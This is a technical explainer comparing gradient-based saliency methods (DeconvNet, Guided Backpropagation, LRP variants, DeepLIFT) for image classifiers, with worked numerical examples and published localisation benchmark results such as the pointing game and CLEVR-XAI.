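Zeiler and Fergus (2013) presented DeconvNet in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to show which pattern in an image excites a unit in the middle of a network. They chose one unit, set all others in its layer to zero and ran the network in reverse down to the pixels. Reversing each layer takes three steps. The first undoes max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The forward pass records the position of each maximum, in what Zeiler and Fergus call switches,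 and the backward pass puts the signal back in that position. The second step sets negative signals to zero. They reasoned that a ReLU's outputs are never negative in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. The third step applies the layer's own filters, flipped.

Simonyan and colleagues compared DeconvNet with the gradient, layer by layer. The flipped filters and the switches do exactly what ordinary backpropagation does, so only the ReLU rule differs. DeconvNet's rule ignores the forward pass. In the worked network, it turns the starting signals (1, −2, 1) into (1, 0, 1), so $h_3$ contributes to the map even though it was off. The resulting map, (0, 2), would be the same for any input. In a network with max-pooling, only the switches tie a DeconvNet map to the image.

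In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found that DeconvNet failed to produce recognisable shapes for the higher layers of a network with no pooling layers. They reasoned that a low-level unit responds to one pattern, which a backward pass can reconstruct without an image, whereas a high-level unit responds to many different images and has no single pattern to show, so its map must depend on the image. They therefore combined DeconvNet's mask with the gradient's. DeconvNet's mask blocks negative signals, which removes the neurons that lower the chosen unit's activation. They called the result Guided Backpropagation because the signal from the higher layers gives additional guidance.

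To compare the methods on the same network, Springenberg's group added max-pooling to it after training, which gave DeconvNet its switches. Guided Backpropagation worked equally well with and without them. Because adding the pooling so late might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, the group also tried CaffeNet, a network trained with max-pooling from the start, and Guided Backpropagation again gave cleaner images. The group judged the images by eye and did not check whether a sharper map is more informative about the network's output.

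In the worked network, Guided Backpropagation keeps only the signal at $h_1$ and gives both inputs a score of 1. The gradient for $x_1$ is −1, and raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 lowers logit A from 1 to 0.9. That decrease comes entirely through $h_2$, which Guided Backpropagation blocks because $h_2$ has a negative weight.

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) write all three rules in the form $h(r) \cdot g'(z)$. For the gradient, $h$ is the identity and $g$ is the ReLU. For DeconvNet, $h$ is the ReLU and $g$ is the identity. For Guided Backpropagation, both are ReLUs. The three methods give the same map in a purely linear network, so the differences between their maps must come from the ReLUs.

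### Relevance and its conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, wanted to split the classifier's output into one contribution per pixel, positive for evidence in favour of the class and negative for evidence against it. They give the output neuron a relevance equal to its own value. Every neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, and each of those adds up what it receives. The total must stay the same from layer to layer:

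$$S_c(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $j$ in layer $l$, and layer 1 holds the pixels. When conservation holds exactly, the pixel scores sum to the logit. This is LRP's counterpart to completeness in Integrated Gradients, where the scores sum to the logit's change from a baseline.

Conservation alone does not determine a map. Bach and colleagues give the example of dividing the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the worked network, $h_1$ contributes 3 to logit A and $h_2$ contributes −2, so they would receive 0.6 and 0.4. These shares sum to the correct total, but $h_2$ would count as evidence for A although it lowers the logit. For this reason, Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy, rather than as one algorithm.

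### LRP-0 and the gradient

The most basic rule shares relevance in proportion to signed contributions. Let $a_j$ be the output of neuron $j$ (for the lowest layer, the input value $x_j$), and let $w_{jk}$ be the weight from $j$ to a neuron $k$ in the layer above. Neuron $k$ computes $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$, where $b_k$ is its bias, and applies its nonlinearity to the result. LRP-0 is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k} R_k$$

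Logit A has a relevance of 1, which the rule distributes to the hidden units as 3, −2 and 0. Unit $h_1$ received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so the rule divides its relevance of 3 into (2, 1). Unit $h_2$ received 2 and −1, so the rule divides its relevance of −2 into (−4, 2). These sum to (−2, 3), the same as gradient × input.

The two agree in every ReLU network, and a short calculation shows why. Take $a_j$ out of the sum and call the rest $c_j$, so that $R_j = a_j c_j$. Putting the same expression for $R_k$ into the rule gives

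$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk} \, \frac{a_k}{z_k} \, c_k$$

The fraction is 1 when the ReLU at $k$ is on, because $a_k = z_k$, and 0 when it is off, because $a_k = 0$. The ReLU's derivative takes the same values, so $c$ follows the same recursion as the gradient. Both recursions start at 1, because the logit's relevance equals the logit. At the input, $c_i$ is therefore $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$, and $R_i = x_i \, \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Sixt and colleagues note that the equivalence also holds for max-pooling layers.

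The proof requires $z_k$ to include the bias, as it does in the original paper. LRP-0 then equals gradient × input with or without biases, but each bias absorbs or adds some relevance, so the scores no longer sum exactly to the logit. Some later formulas, including the one in *EVO-LRP* (2025), leave the bias out of the denominator, which restores conservation but breaks the equivalence. Both properties hold together only in a network without biases. For example, the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ outputs 3 at $x = 2$. With the bias in the denominator, $x$ scores 2, which equals gradient × input, and the bias receives the remaining 1. Without the bias in the denominator, $x$ scores 3.

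### LRP-ε as a modified gradient

Bach and colleagues saw a danger in dividing by $z_k$. When positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, $z_k$ is close to zero and the individual shares become enormous. LRP-ε adds a small constant with the same sign as $z_k$ to the denominator:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} R_k$$

The constant absorbs some relevance at every neuron, and if it is very large it absorbs nearly everything.

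The fraction $a_k / z_k$ in the proof is the output of a neuron's nonlinearity $f$ divided by its input $z$. Ancona and colleagues replace each slope $f'(z)$ with this ratio, $g(z) = f(z)/z$, which lets them compute LRP-ε as a modified gradient multiplied by the input. The constant ε only stabilises the denominator of $g$. A programmer need not write a separate backward pass, because a function of a few lines can make the software use $g$ in place of the slope during ordinary backpropagation.

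The rewriting also shows when dividing by a small $z_k$ causes problems. For a ReLU, the ratio never exceeds 1, however small $z$ is, because the relevance of a weakly active neuron shrinks with $z$. For tanh, the ratio is the average slope between 0 and $z$, which approaches the true slope as $z$ goes to zero. A sigmoid outputs 0.5 when its input is 0, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, although its slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues suspect that such large ratios are why LRP-ε concentrated its scores on a few pixels in their sigmoid network.

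In a ReLU network, then, ε is hardly needed to prevent division by zero. A larger ε replaces the factor of 1 for an active ReLU with $z/(z + \varepsilon)$, which reduces the signal most for weakly active neurons. With $\varepsilon = 1$ in both layers, $h_1$ keeps three quarters of its signal and $h_2$ keeps half. The map for logit A becomes (−0.25, 0.875), which sums to 0.625 instead of 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) states that the rule is meant to reduce gradient noise, and this weakening of the signal could be how it does so.

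### Rules that favour positive contributions

LRP-0 and LRP-ε heatmaps have the same speckled noise as gradient maps. The other rules treat positive and negative contributions differently, so LRP with these rules is no longer a gradient method.

LRP-αβ normalises the two kinds of contribution separately. With $+$ and $-$ for the positive and negative parts,

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^+} - \beta \, \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'} (a_{j'} w_{j'k})^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

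Bach and colleagues proposed the rule to keep the shares bounded without an ε that absorbs relevance. This works because contributions of opposite sign cannot cancel in either denominator. The rule also lets the user choose how much weight to give negative evidence.

The rule appears in the literature with two sign conventions. Bach and colleagues put a plus sign before β and require $\alpha + \beta = 1$, so their β is the negative of the β in the later convention. Their example sets both constants to ½, which gives a neuron's negative contributors a positive share of its relevance. The version in *EVO-LRP* rules this out by requiring $\beta \geq 0$.

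LRP-αβ conserves relevance only if every neuron that passes on relevance has both positive and negative contributions, although *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* says conservation is guaranteed. In the worked network, $h_1$ has only positive contributions, so with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ it would pass on twice the relevance it received, with no negative share to offset the excess.

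Setting α to 1 and β to 0 removes the second fraction and leaves the z+ rule. Each neuron now divides its relevance among only the neurons that contributed positively to it, in proportion to their contributions. Every share is between 0 and 1, so a positive logit produces a map without negative scores. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that this is the only αβ setting that also follows from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which derives propagation rules from a linear approximation of each neuron. For logit A, only $h_1$ makes a positive contribution, so it receives the whole relevance of 1 and divides it 2 to 1 between the inputs, which gives the map (2/3, 1/3).

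LRP-γ lies between LRP-0 and the z+ rule. It multiplies the positive weights by $1 + \gamma$, leaves the negative ones as they are, and shares relevance in proportion to the resulting contributions. With $v_{jk}$ for the adjusted weight,

$$v_{jk} = \begin{cases} (1 + \gamma)\, w_{jk} & \text{if } w_{jk} > 0 \\ w_{jk} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j v_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i v_{ik}} R_k$$

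When γ is 0, the rule is LRP-0 and the map for logit A is (−2, 3). At γ = 0.25, which *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes as the common value, the map is about (−0.48, 1.48). As γ grows without limit, the map approaches the z+ map of (0.67, 0.33). The score of $x_1$ changes from negative to positive as γ increases, and nothing in the network determines which γ to use.

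### Composite LRP

A composite uses different rules in different layers. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* tests a version that uses LRP-ε in the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-γ in the convolutional layers, except the first, which uses the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule. This rule is for inputs that lie between known limits, as pixel values do. It measures each pixel from its lowest possible value where the weight is positive and from its highest where the weight is negative, so no share of relevance is negative. It can also give relevance to a black pixel, which LRP-0 and the z+ rule never do if black is zero.

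LRP-ε is used near the output because it counts evidence for and against the class equally, so the relevance of each high-level feature depends on the logit being explained. The rule for lower layers should keep the signs that the upper layers have assigned, which LRP-0 can change. When $h_2$ has a relevance of −2, LRP-0 sends −4 to one input and +2 to the other. The z+ rule sends −2 and 0, so a neuron with negative relevance passes down nothing positive. LRP-γ does the same less strictly. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* adds that the lower layers need a smoother rule because they are close to the map that people look at. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reverses this arrangement and assigns LRP-γ to the upper layers.

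The network in the worked example has one layer of each kind. If we apply LRP-0 at the logit and the z+ rule below it, $h_1$ receives a relevance of 3 and passes (2, 1) to the inputs, while $h_2$ receives −2 and passes on (−2, 0). Adding these contributions gives a composite map of (0, 1) for logit A.

Other composites exist, so the word "composite" does not specify a method either. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* combines LRP-ε (ε = 1) in the final classification layer with LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. Only one logit has any relevance in the final layer, so changing ε there rescales all the scores by the same factor and leaves their pattern unchanged.

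Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) admit that this best practice had spread "tacitly", based on how heatmaps looked to people. They tested it and report that composites, which use different rules for different layers, locate objects and distinguish classes better than a single rule for all layers. Three of the paper's authors also invented LRP: Binder, Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin (named as Sebastian Bach on the original paper). *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* objects that users have to choose the constants and the mixture of rules anew for each dataset.

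### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT is a close relative that reintroduces the baseline. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records every neuron's value each time. In the backward pass, the basic version (the "Rescale" rule) replaces the slope of each nonlinearity by a finite difference. As Ancona and colleagues write it,

$$g(z) = \frac{f(z) - f(\bar z)}{z - \bar z}$$

where $\bar z$ is the value of $z$ for the baseline. The last step multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$ instead of $x_i$.

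DeepLIFT is the same as LRP-ε when the network has no biases, its nonlinearities map zero to zero, and the baseline is all zeros, because every $\bar z$ is then zero. It therefore gives (−2, 3) for logit A. The two methods differ under saturation. In the one-ReLU network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is ½, so DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of $2 \times ½ = 1$. Integrated Gradients gives the same score but needs many steps to approximate it, while LRP-0 gives zero.

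Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated Integrated Gradients well and was much faster, but the approximation was poor in recurrent networks that multiply one neuron's value by another's. For example, with the product $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, DeepLIFT's scores do not sum to the change in the output. Such products are also one reason attention layers need their own LRP rules.

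### A second logit

Suppose the same network has another logit, B, with weights 2, −1 and 3 on the three hidden units. Its value for the input (2, 1) is $6 - 1 + 0 = 5$.

| Method | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | (−0.92, 2.92) | (0.84, 3.16) |
| Gradient × input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (both from zero) | (−2, 3) | (2, 3) |
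| DeconvNet | (0, 2) | (−1, 5) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| z+ rule | (0.67, 0.33) | (3.33, 1.67) |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (−0.48, 1.48) | (2.56, 2.44) |
| Composite (LRP-0, then z+) | (0, 1) | (3, 2) |

Increasing $x_1$ lowers logit A and raises logit B, so the gradient for $x_1$ is negative for A and positive for B. The Guided Backpropagation map for B is twice the map for A, and the z+ map for B is five times the map for A. A heatmap usually scales its colours to the largest score, so with either method the heatmaps for the two logits would look the same. The composite avoids this because its top layer still accounts for $h_2$ counting more heavily against A than against B.

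The example depends on its weights. Of the two active units, both logits have a positive weight on $h_1$ and a negative one on $h_2$. Guided Backpropagation and the z+ rule therefore discard everything that comes through $h_2$. For a logit with weights of 1 on both units, Guided Backpropagation would give (2, 0). But in deep networks, maps can become nearly the same for every class even when the signs of the weights differ, for reasons that involve the whole chain of layers.

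### What is lost

Scores from a modified backward pass need not be the gradient of any function, so, unlike a gradient, they need not predict how a small change to the input will affect the output. Springenberg and colleagues call their result an "imputed version" of the gradient.

With one hidden layer, Guided Backpropagation computes the true gradient of a different network, a copy without the hidden units that have negative output weights. With two hidden layers, its output may not be the gradient of any continuous function. An example is $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ with positive inputs. The gradient is (1, −1) where $x_1$ is larger and (0, 0) where $x_2$ is larger. Guided Backpropagation blocks the −1 and gives (1, 0) and (0, 0). A function with those slopes would rise with $x_1$ on one side of the line $x_1 = x_2$ and be constant on the other, so the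 two sides could not match all along the line.

No such function exists for the z+ rule either. For inputs near (2, 1), the rule gives input $i$ the score $x_i \times (3x_2 - x_1)/(x_1 + x_2)$ for logit A. The factor after $x_i$ replaces the gradient and is the same for both inputs. If a function's two slopes are always equal, the function and its slopes depend only on the sum $x_1 + x_2$. But this factor is 1/3 at (2, 1) and 0.6 at (1.8, 1.2), even though the sum is 3 at both points.

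The backward pass of Guided Backpropagation is also nonlinear, as Sixt and colleagues note, which matters when explaining why a network prefers one class to another. The gradient of logit A minus logit B is the difference of the two gradients, (−2, 0). The logit difference has weights −1, −1 and −2 on the hidden units, all negative, so Guided Backpropagation returns (0, 0), as if neither input mattered.

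Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet and the z+ rule also violate implementation invariance. If we replace $h_2$ with two identical copies, whose weights to logit A are 1 and −3, the weights still add up to −2, so the output is the same for every input. The gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 maps don't change. The Guided Backpropagation map changes from (1, 1) to (2, 0), because a positive signal now passes back through the copy with weight 1. The z+ map changes from (0.67, 0.33) to (0.75, 0.25), and the DeconvNet map from (0, 2) to (1, 1). The composite map stays the same here only because the composite uses LRP-0 for the layer with the copies. In a deeper network, copies that feed a z+ layer would change the composite map too.

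An input that has no effect can gain a score in the same way. In the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, the last two terms always cancel. Yet with the input (2, 1), the z+ rule gives $x_2$ a third of the relevance, and Guided Backpropagation gives it the same score as $x_1$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes more generally that some LRP rules give nonzero relevance to inputs on which the function does not depend. It also says that LRP is implementation invariant for the standard rules on certain kinds of network. That is true of fewer rules than the wording suggests, because z+ is a standard rule and the network with the copied unit is an ordinary ReLU network.

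DeepLIFT passes the test with the copied unit but fails others. For example, the functions $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$ are equal for all inputs, but with the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT gives attributions of (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

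### Why LRP's inventors accept this

Bach and colleagues wrote two years before Sundararajan and colleagues made implementation invariance an axiom, so the paper by Bach and colleagues doesn't directly respond to it, but it does give reasons for not using derivatives.

LRP can be applied to any classifier that works in layers, even if those layers are not smooth or continuous. Bach and colleagues applied it to a classifier that was not a neural network and that included a discontinuous step, the ranking of local image features. They had trained the classifier to distinguish images containing polygons from images with only circles or no shapes, without labeling where the shapes were. The LRP heatmap was positive around the polygons and weakly negative around the circles.

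LRP was also designed to avoid choosing a reference image, so it uses only the original image. The alternative considered was a Taylor expansion, which explains the output by its slope at a nearby image where the classifier is undecided. The nearest such image may look identical to the original, in which case the difference between the two explains nothing.

The reason that bears most directly on invariance is that they want the backward relevance messages to reflect the messages that neurons pass forward during classification. If a map is meant to describe how a network calculates its output, and not just the resulting function, then two networks that compute the same function in different ways may have different maps. In a later overview, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Montavon, Binder and colleagues focus on practice and recommend the method because it scales to highly complex networks.

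The argument from generality is weak for ReLU classifiers, because their gradients exist almost everywhere. The argument from the network's calculation is stronger, but it would also justify a map that changes when a neuron is replaced by two copies that always output the same number. Conservation doesn't determine which rule is right either, because LRP-0 and the z+ rule both conserve relevance exactly for logit A but give $x_1$ scores of opposite sign.

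## Which methods mark edges and which mark object regions?

SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and LRP mostly mark edges, texture or scattered pixels in a photograph, and none reliably marks a whole object. They differ mainly in how clean the edges look and how much speckle surrounds the edges.

### The same photograph, method by method

Adebayo and colleagues show several Inception v3 saliency maps side by side for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird. The gradient map is speckled, somewhat more densely on the bird than elsewhere, and the SmoothGrad map has tighter clusters of speckle on the bird. The Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps are also speckled, but they keep enough of the photograph's structure to show the bird's shape. The Guided Backpropagation map has thin, clean outlines.

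*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) found the same contrast on VGG-16 with photographs from PASCAL VOC, a collection of images with labelled objects. The gradient and Integrated Gradients gave noisy maps. Guided Backpropagation gave clear edges, but it outlined every object in the picture, including objects of other classes.

The best-known LRP example, from the overview by Montavon and colleagues, is a photograph of a castle, also on VGG-16. Using LRP-0 in every layer produces a speckled map. Using LRP-γ in every layer produces dense contours, but marks a lamp post as well as the castle. The z+ rule also produces contours. The composite map keeps the castle's contours and mostly leaves out the lamp post. This comparison was made by eye on one image, chosen by people who helped develop the method.

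Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, report that the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients tend to mark an object's boundary more than its interior, and that the boundaries are noisy. Grad-CAM marks broad regions without clear boundaries. It weights each channel of the last convolutional layer by its average gradient, adds the channels up and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The maps are this coarse partly because that layer is only a 14 × 14 grid in VGG-16 and a 7 × 7 grid in ResNet-50.

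### Why the gradient changes at an edge

The gradient of even a very simple convolutional network shows edges. Adebayo and colleagues take a network that applies one 3 × 3 filter $w$ at every position of a grey image, puts each result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \mathrm{ReLU}\big((w * x)_{ij}\big)$$

Each pixel away from the border feeds nine ReLUs, one through each weight of the filter. A small change to the pixel changes the output of each ReLU in proportion to that weight if the ReLU is on, and not at all if it is off. With $a_{ij} = 1$ for a ReLU that is on and 0 for one that is off, the gradient is

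$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

Image brightness affects this sum only by switching ReLUs on or off. In an evenly lit area, all nine ReLUs around a pixel are in the same state, so every pixel there has the same gradient. Near an edge, some may be on and others off, which changes the gradient.

A single row of pixels can show this. Suppose the filter doubles each pixel's brightness and subtracts that of its right-hand neighbour, and the row goes from a dark area with brightness 1 to a bright area with brightness 4. At the last dark pixel the filter gives $2 \times 1 - 4 = -2$, so the ReLU there is off, while all the others are on.

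| | Dark | Dark | Last dark pixel | First bright pixel | Bright | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.74 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 1 | −1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| z+ rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat areas, although they differ in brightness, and changes only at the edge. SmoothGrad preserves the edge because the noise rarely switches that one ReLU on. Guided Backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient here because every signal reaching a ReLU from above is +1, so it has no negative signals to block.

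If the row runs from bright to dark, every ReLU stays on and the gradient is 1 throughout, so this filter misses the edge. A real first layer has dozens of filters, which together respond to edges in many directions. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that a similar principle may hold for stacked layers. The later layers of a trained network weight the filters differently across the image, so the gradient may vary even in an evenly lit area.

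### Multiplying by the image

Gradient × input and Integrated Gradients also pick up edges from the photograph itself. In the table, the gradient is the same in the dark and bright areas, but gradient × input is 1 in the dark area and 4 in the bright one. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives the same values as gradient × input because this small network has no biases.

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random vectors in place of gradients to see how much of a map can come from the image alone. The image's structure dominated the product, especially in sparse images such as MNIST digits, where the background is zero. A map made by multiplying the image by the gradient can therefore show a recognisable digit or bird even when the gradient contains no information about it.

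The effect depends on which colour the software encodes as zero, because pixels of that colour are always zero in the gradient × input map. Two networks that respond identically to a photograph can therefore have different gradient × input maps. The plain gradient does not change when the zero point moves.

### Filters that respond to edges

Training adds a third source, because many first-layer filters in image classifiers learn to respond to edges at a particular angle and give almost nothing in flat areas. The simplest such filter subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. On the row above, it gives 3 at the edge and 0 everywhere else.

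The z+ rule distributes relevance according to each neuron's contribution, so a filter that outputs zero passes no relevance down. With the difference filter, the first bright pixel receives the entire relevance of 3 and every other pixel receives zero, which marks only the edge. Composites that use LRP-γ or the z+ rule in the lower layers highlight contours for the same reason.

The gradient through an active ReLU doesn't depend on how strongly the ReLU is on. Suppose camera noise makes a clear sky alternate between brightness 4 and 4.01. The difference filter then gives 0.01, −0.01, 0.01 and so on, which switches every second ReLU off, and the gradient in the sky alternates between 1 and −1. With this filter, the gradient at a real edge can be no larger. The z+ rule assigns the same pixels a relevance of at most 0.01. This may be one reason gradient maps contain speckle in flat areas and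 z+ maps are much cleaner.

Guided Backpropagation doesn't weight neurons by their activity either. Nie and colleagues attribute its clean outlines to blocking negative signals, which partially recovers the image.

### A comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness and needs no classifier or training data. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on three photographs and compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3, by eye, by SSIM and by similarity in local edge directions. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector's output. They also looked much like the photographs multiplied by that output, a step that blacks out everything except the edges.

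A saliency map that looks like an edge map can still be correct, because the network may recognise a bird by its outline. But a clean outline is weak evidence about what the network uses, because an edge detector can produce one without access to the network. A weight-randomisation test gives stronger evidence.

### The pointing game

Localisation tests score saliency maps numerically instead of relying on visual impression. The most common one for these methods is the pointing game. For each object class in a photograph, it takes the highest-scoring pixel in the map for that class and counts a hit if the pixel falls on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one.

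Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, ran the pointing game on 4952 test images from PASCAL VOC and about 50,000 from COCO, whose objects are smaller. The table gives the percentage of hits for all images and for difficult ones, where objects of the target class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

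| Images and network | Centre of the image | DeconvNet | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation | Excitation Backpropagation | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, all, VGG-16 | 69.6 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 86.6 |
| VOC, all, ResNet-50 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 77.2 | 84.4 | 90.4 |
| VOC, difficult, VGG-16 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 56.6 | 74.0 |
| VOC, difficult, ResNet-50 | 42.4 | 44.7 | 56.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 | 82.3 |
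| COCO, all, VGG-16 | 27.8 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 39.8 | 54.2 |
| COCO, all, ResNet-50 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 42.1 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| COCO, difficult, VGG-16 | 19.5 | 23.0 | 31.4 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 49.0 |
| COCO, difficult, ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 21.9 | 29.4 | 35.3 | 43.9 | 52.3 |

Always pointing at the centre of a VOC photograph scores 69.6%, because photographers tend to put the subject there. On ResNet-50, the plain gradient scores less than three points higher than this, and DeconvNet scores lower. The methods' scores differ more on the difficult images.

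Guided Backpropagation's cleaner maps don't consistently locate the object more often than the gradient's. Over all images, Guided Backpropagation scores slightly lower than the gradient for VGG-16 on VOC and slightly higher on COCO. For ResNet-50, it scores about five points higher on VOC and about seven points higher on COCO.

Excitation Backpropagation is equivalent to applying the z+ rule in every layer. However, users can stop at any convolutional layer and enlarge the resulting map, as with Grad-CAM, instead of continuing to the pixels. Its scores may therefore be weak evidence about the contours that the z+ rule produces at pixel level.

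In Li and colleagues' own pointing game, Integrated Gradients was among the weaker methods, along with the gradient and Guided Backpropagation, and did worse than Grad-CAM.

### How pooling and blurring change the score

A test of location needs one score per pixel, but the gradient of a colour image has three values per pixel, one for each channel. The rule for combining channels can matter as much as the choice of method. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) computed gradient maps at various layers, which can have hundreds of channels, and reported the best layer for each method. On VOC with ResNet-50, the gradient scored 83.9% when they took the largest absolute value across channels and 80.0% when they took the sum. On the difficult images, the corresponding scores were 70.3% and 62.9% for ResNet-50, and 66.4% and 57.9% for VGG-16. The sum does worse, probably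 because positive and negative gradients cancel.

Squaring has a larger effect on tests that measure what share of the map's total score falls on the object. Suppose 100 object pixels score 3 each and 900 background pixels score 1 each. The object has 300 of the total score of 1200, or 25%. Squaring the scores raises its share to 900 of 1800, or 50%, without changing the ranking of the pixels.

Blurring mainly affects the pointing game, which depends only on the highest-scoring pixel. Suppose a speckled map has one isolated score of 10 in the background and a 3 × 3 block of 4s on the object. The raw map misses. Averaging each pixel over the 3 × 3 square around it lowers the isolated score to about 1.1 but leaves the centre of the block at 4, so the blurred map hits. Blurring should therefore help speckled maps most. Fong and colleagues blurred the maps from their own method with a filter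 as wide as 9% of the image's shorter side. That method's masks contain only zeros and ones, so they have no single highest pixel.

### CLEVR-XAI: a test with a known target

Photographs don't come with a record of which pixels a network should use. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes to get closer to such a record. Each of the 10,000 images shows three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface and comes with questions such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. A network has to find the sphere to answer, so a good map should highlight the sphere and not the other objects.

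The network combines a four-layer convolutional part with a part that reads the question. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The main measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the map's total score that falls on the target. The averages below are for correctly answered simple questions.

| Method | All targets | Targets of more than 1000 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, z+ with the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ rule at the input | 0.85 | 0.91 |
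| LRP, z+ in every layer | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

LRP scores highest in both columns, but much of the order among the other methods depends on the size of the target. On large objects, the plain gradient scores higher than SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. Scores also vary a lot between questions, with a standard deviation over all targets of 0.17 for the best LRP variant and 0.35 for the gradient.

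These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried several versions of each method and ten ways of combining the colour channels, then kept whichever scored highest on the benchmark. Squared scores gave the highest mass accuracy. SmoothGrad reached its figure with 300 samples and a noise level of 0.05. With at most 100 samples and a noise level of 0.10 or more, close to what Smilkov and colleagues recommend, it would have scored at least 0.10 lower, roughly level with the gradient.

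Integrated Gradients depended even more on its settings. Its mass accuracy was only 0.27 with a black baseline. The 0.71 in the table comes from a baseline with the average colour of the training images, a grey close to that of the surface in the scenes. The method multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so pixels close to the baseline score close to zero. The grey baseline therefore removes most of the background from the map, whatever the gradients are. At least part of the improvement probably comes from this multiplication. Arras and colleagues make the same point about gradient × input, which they expect would have done better with pixel values centred on zero.

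For LRP, using the z+ rule in all hidden layers did as well as or better than composites, which use different rules in different layers. Using LRP-ε in the last three layers gave equal or slightly lower scores, using it in all fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it in every layer did very poorly. Kohlbrenner and colleagues had found that composites located objects better in ordinary image classifiers. In CLEVR-XAI, however, the question already affects the hidden layers, so the network can single out an object before its final layers, and using a different rule in those final layers helps less.

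Grad-CAM, which did so well in the pointing game, was one of the two worst methods here, along with DeconvNet.

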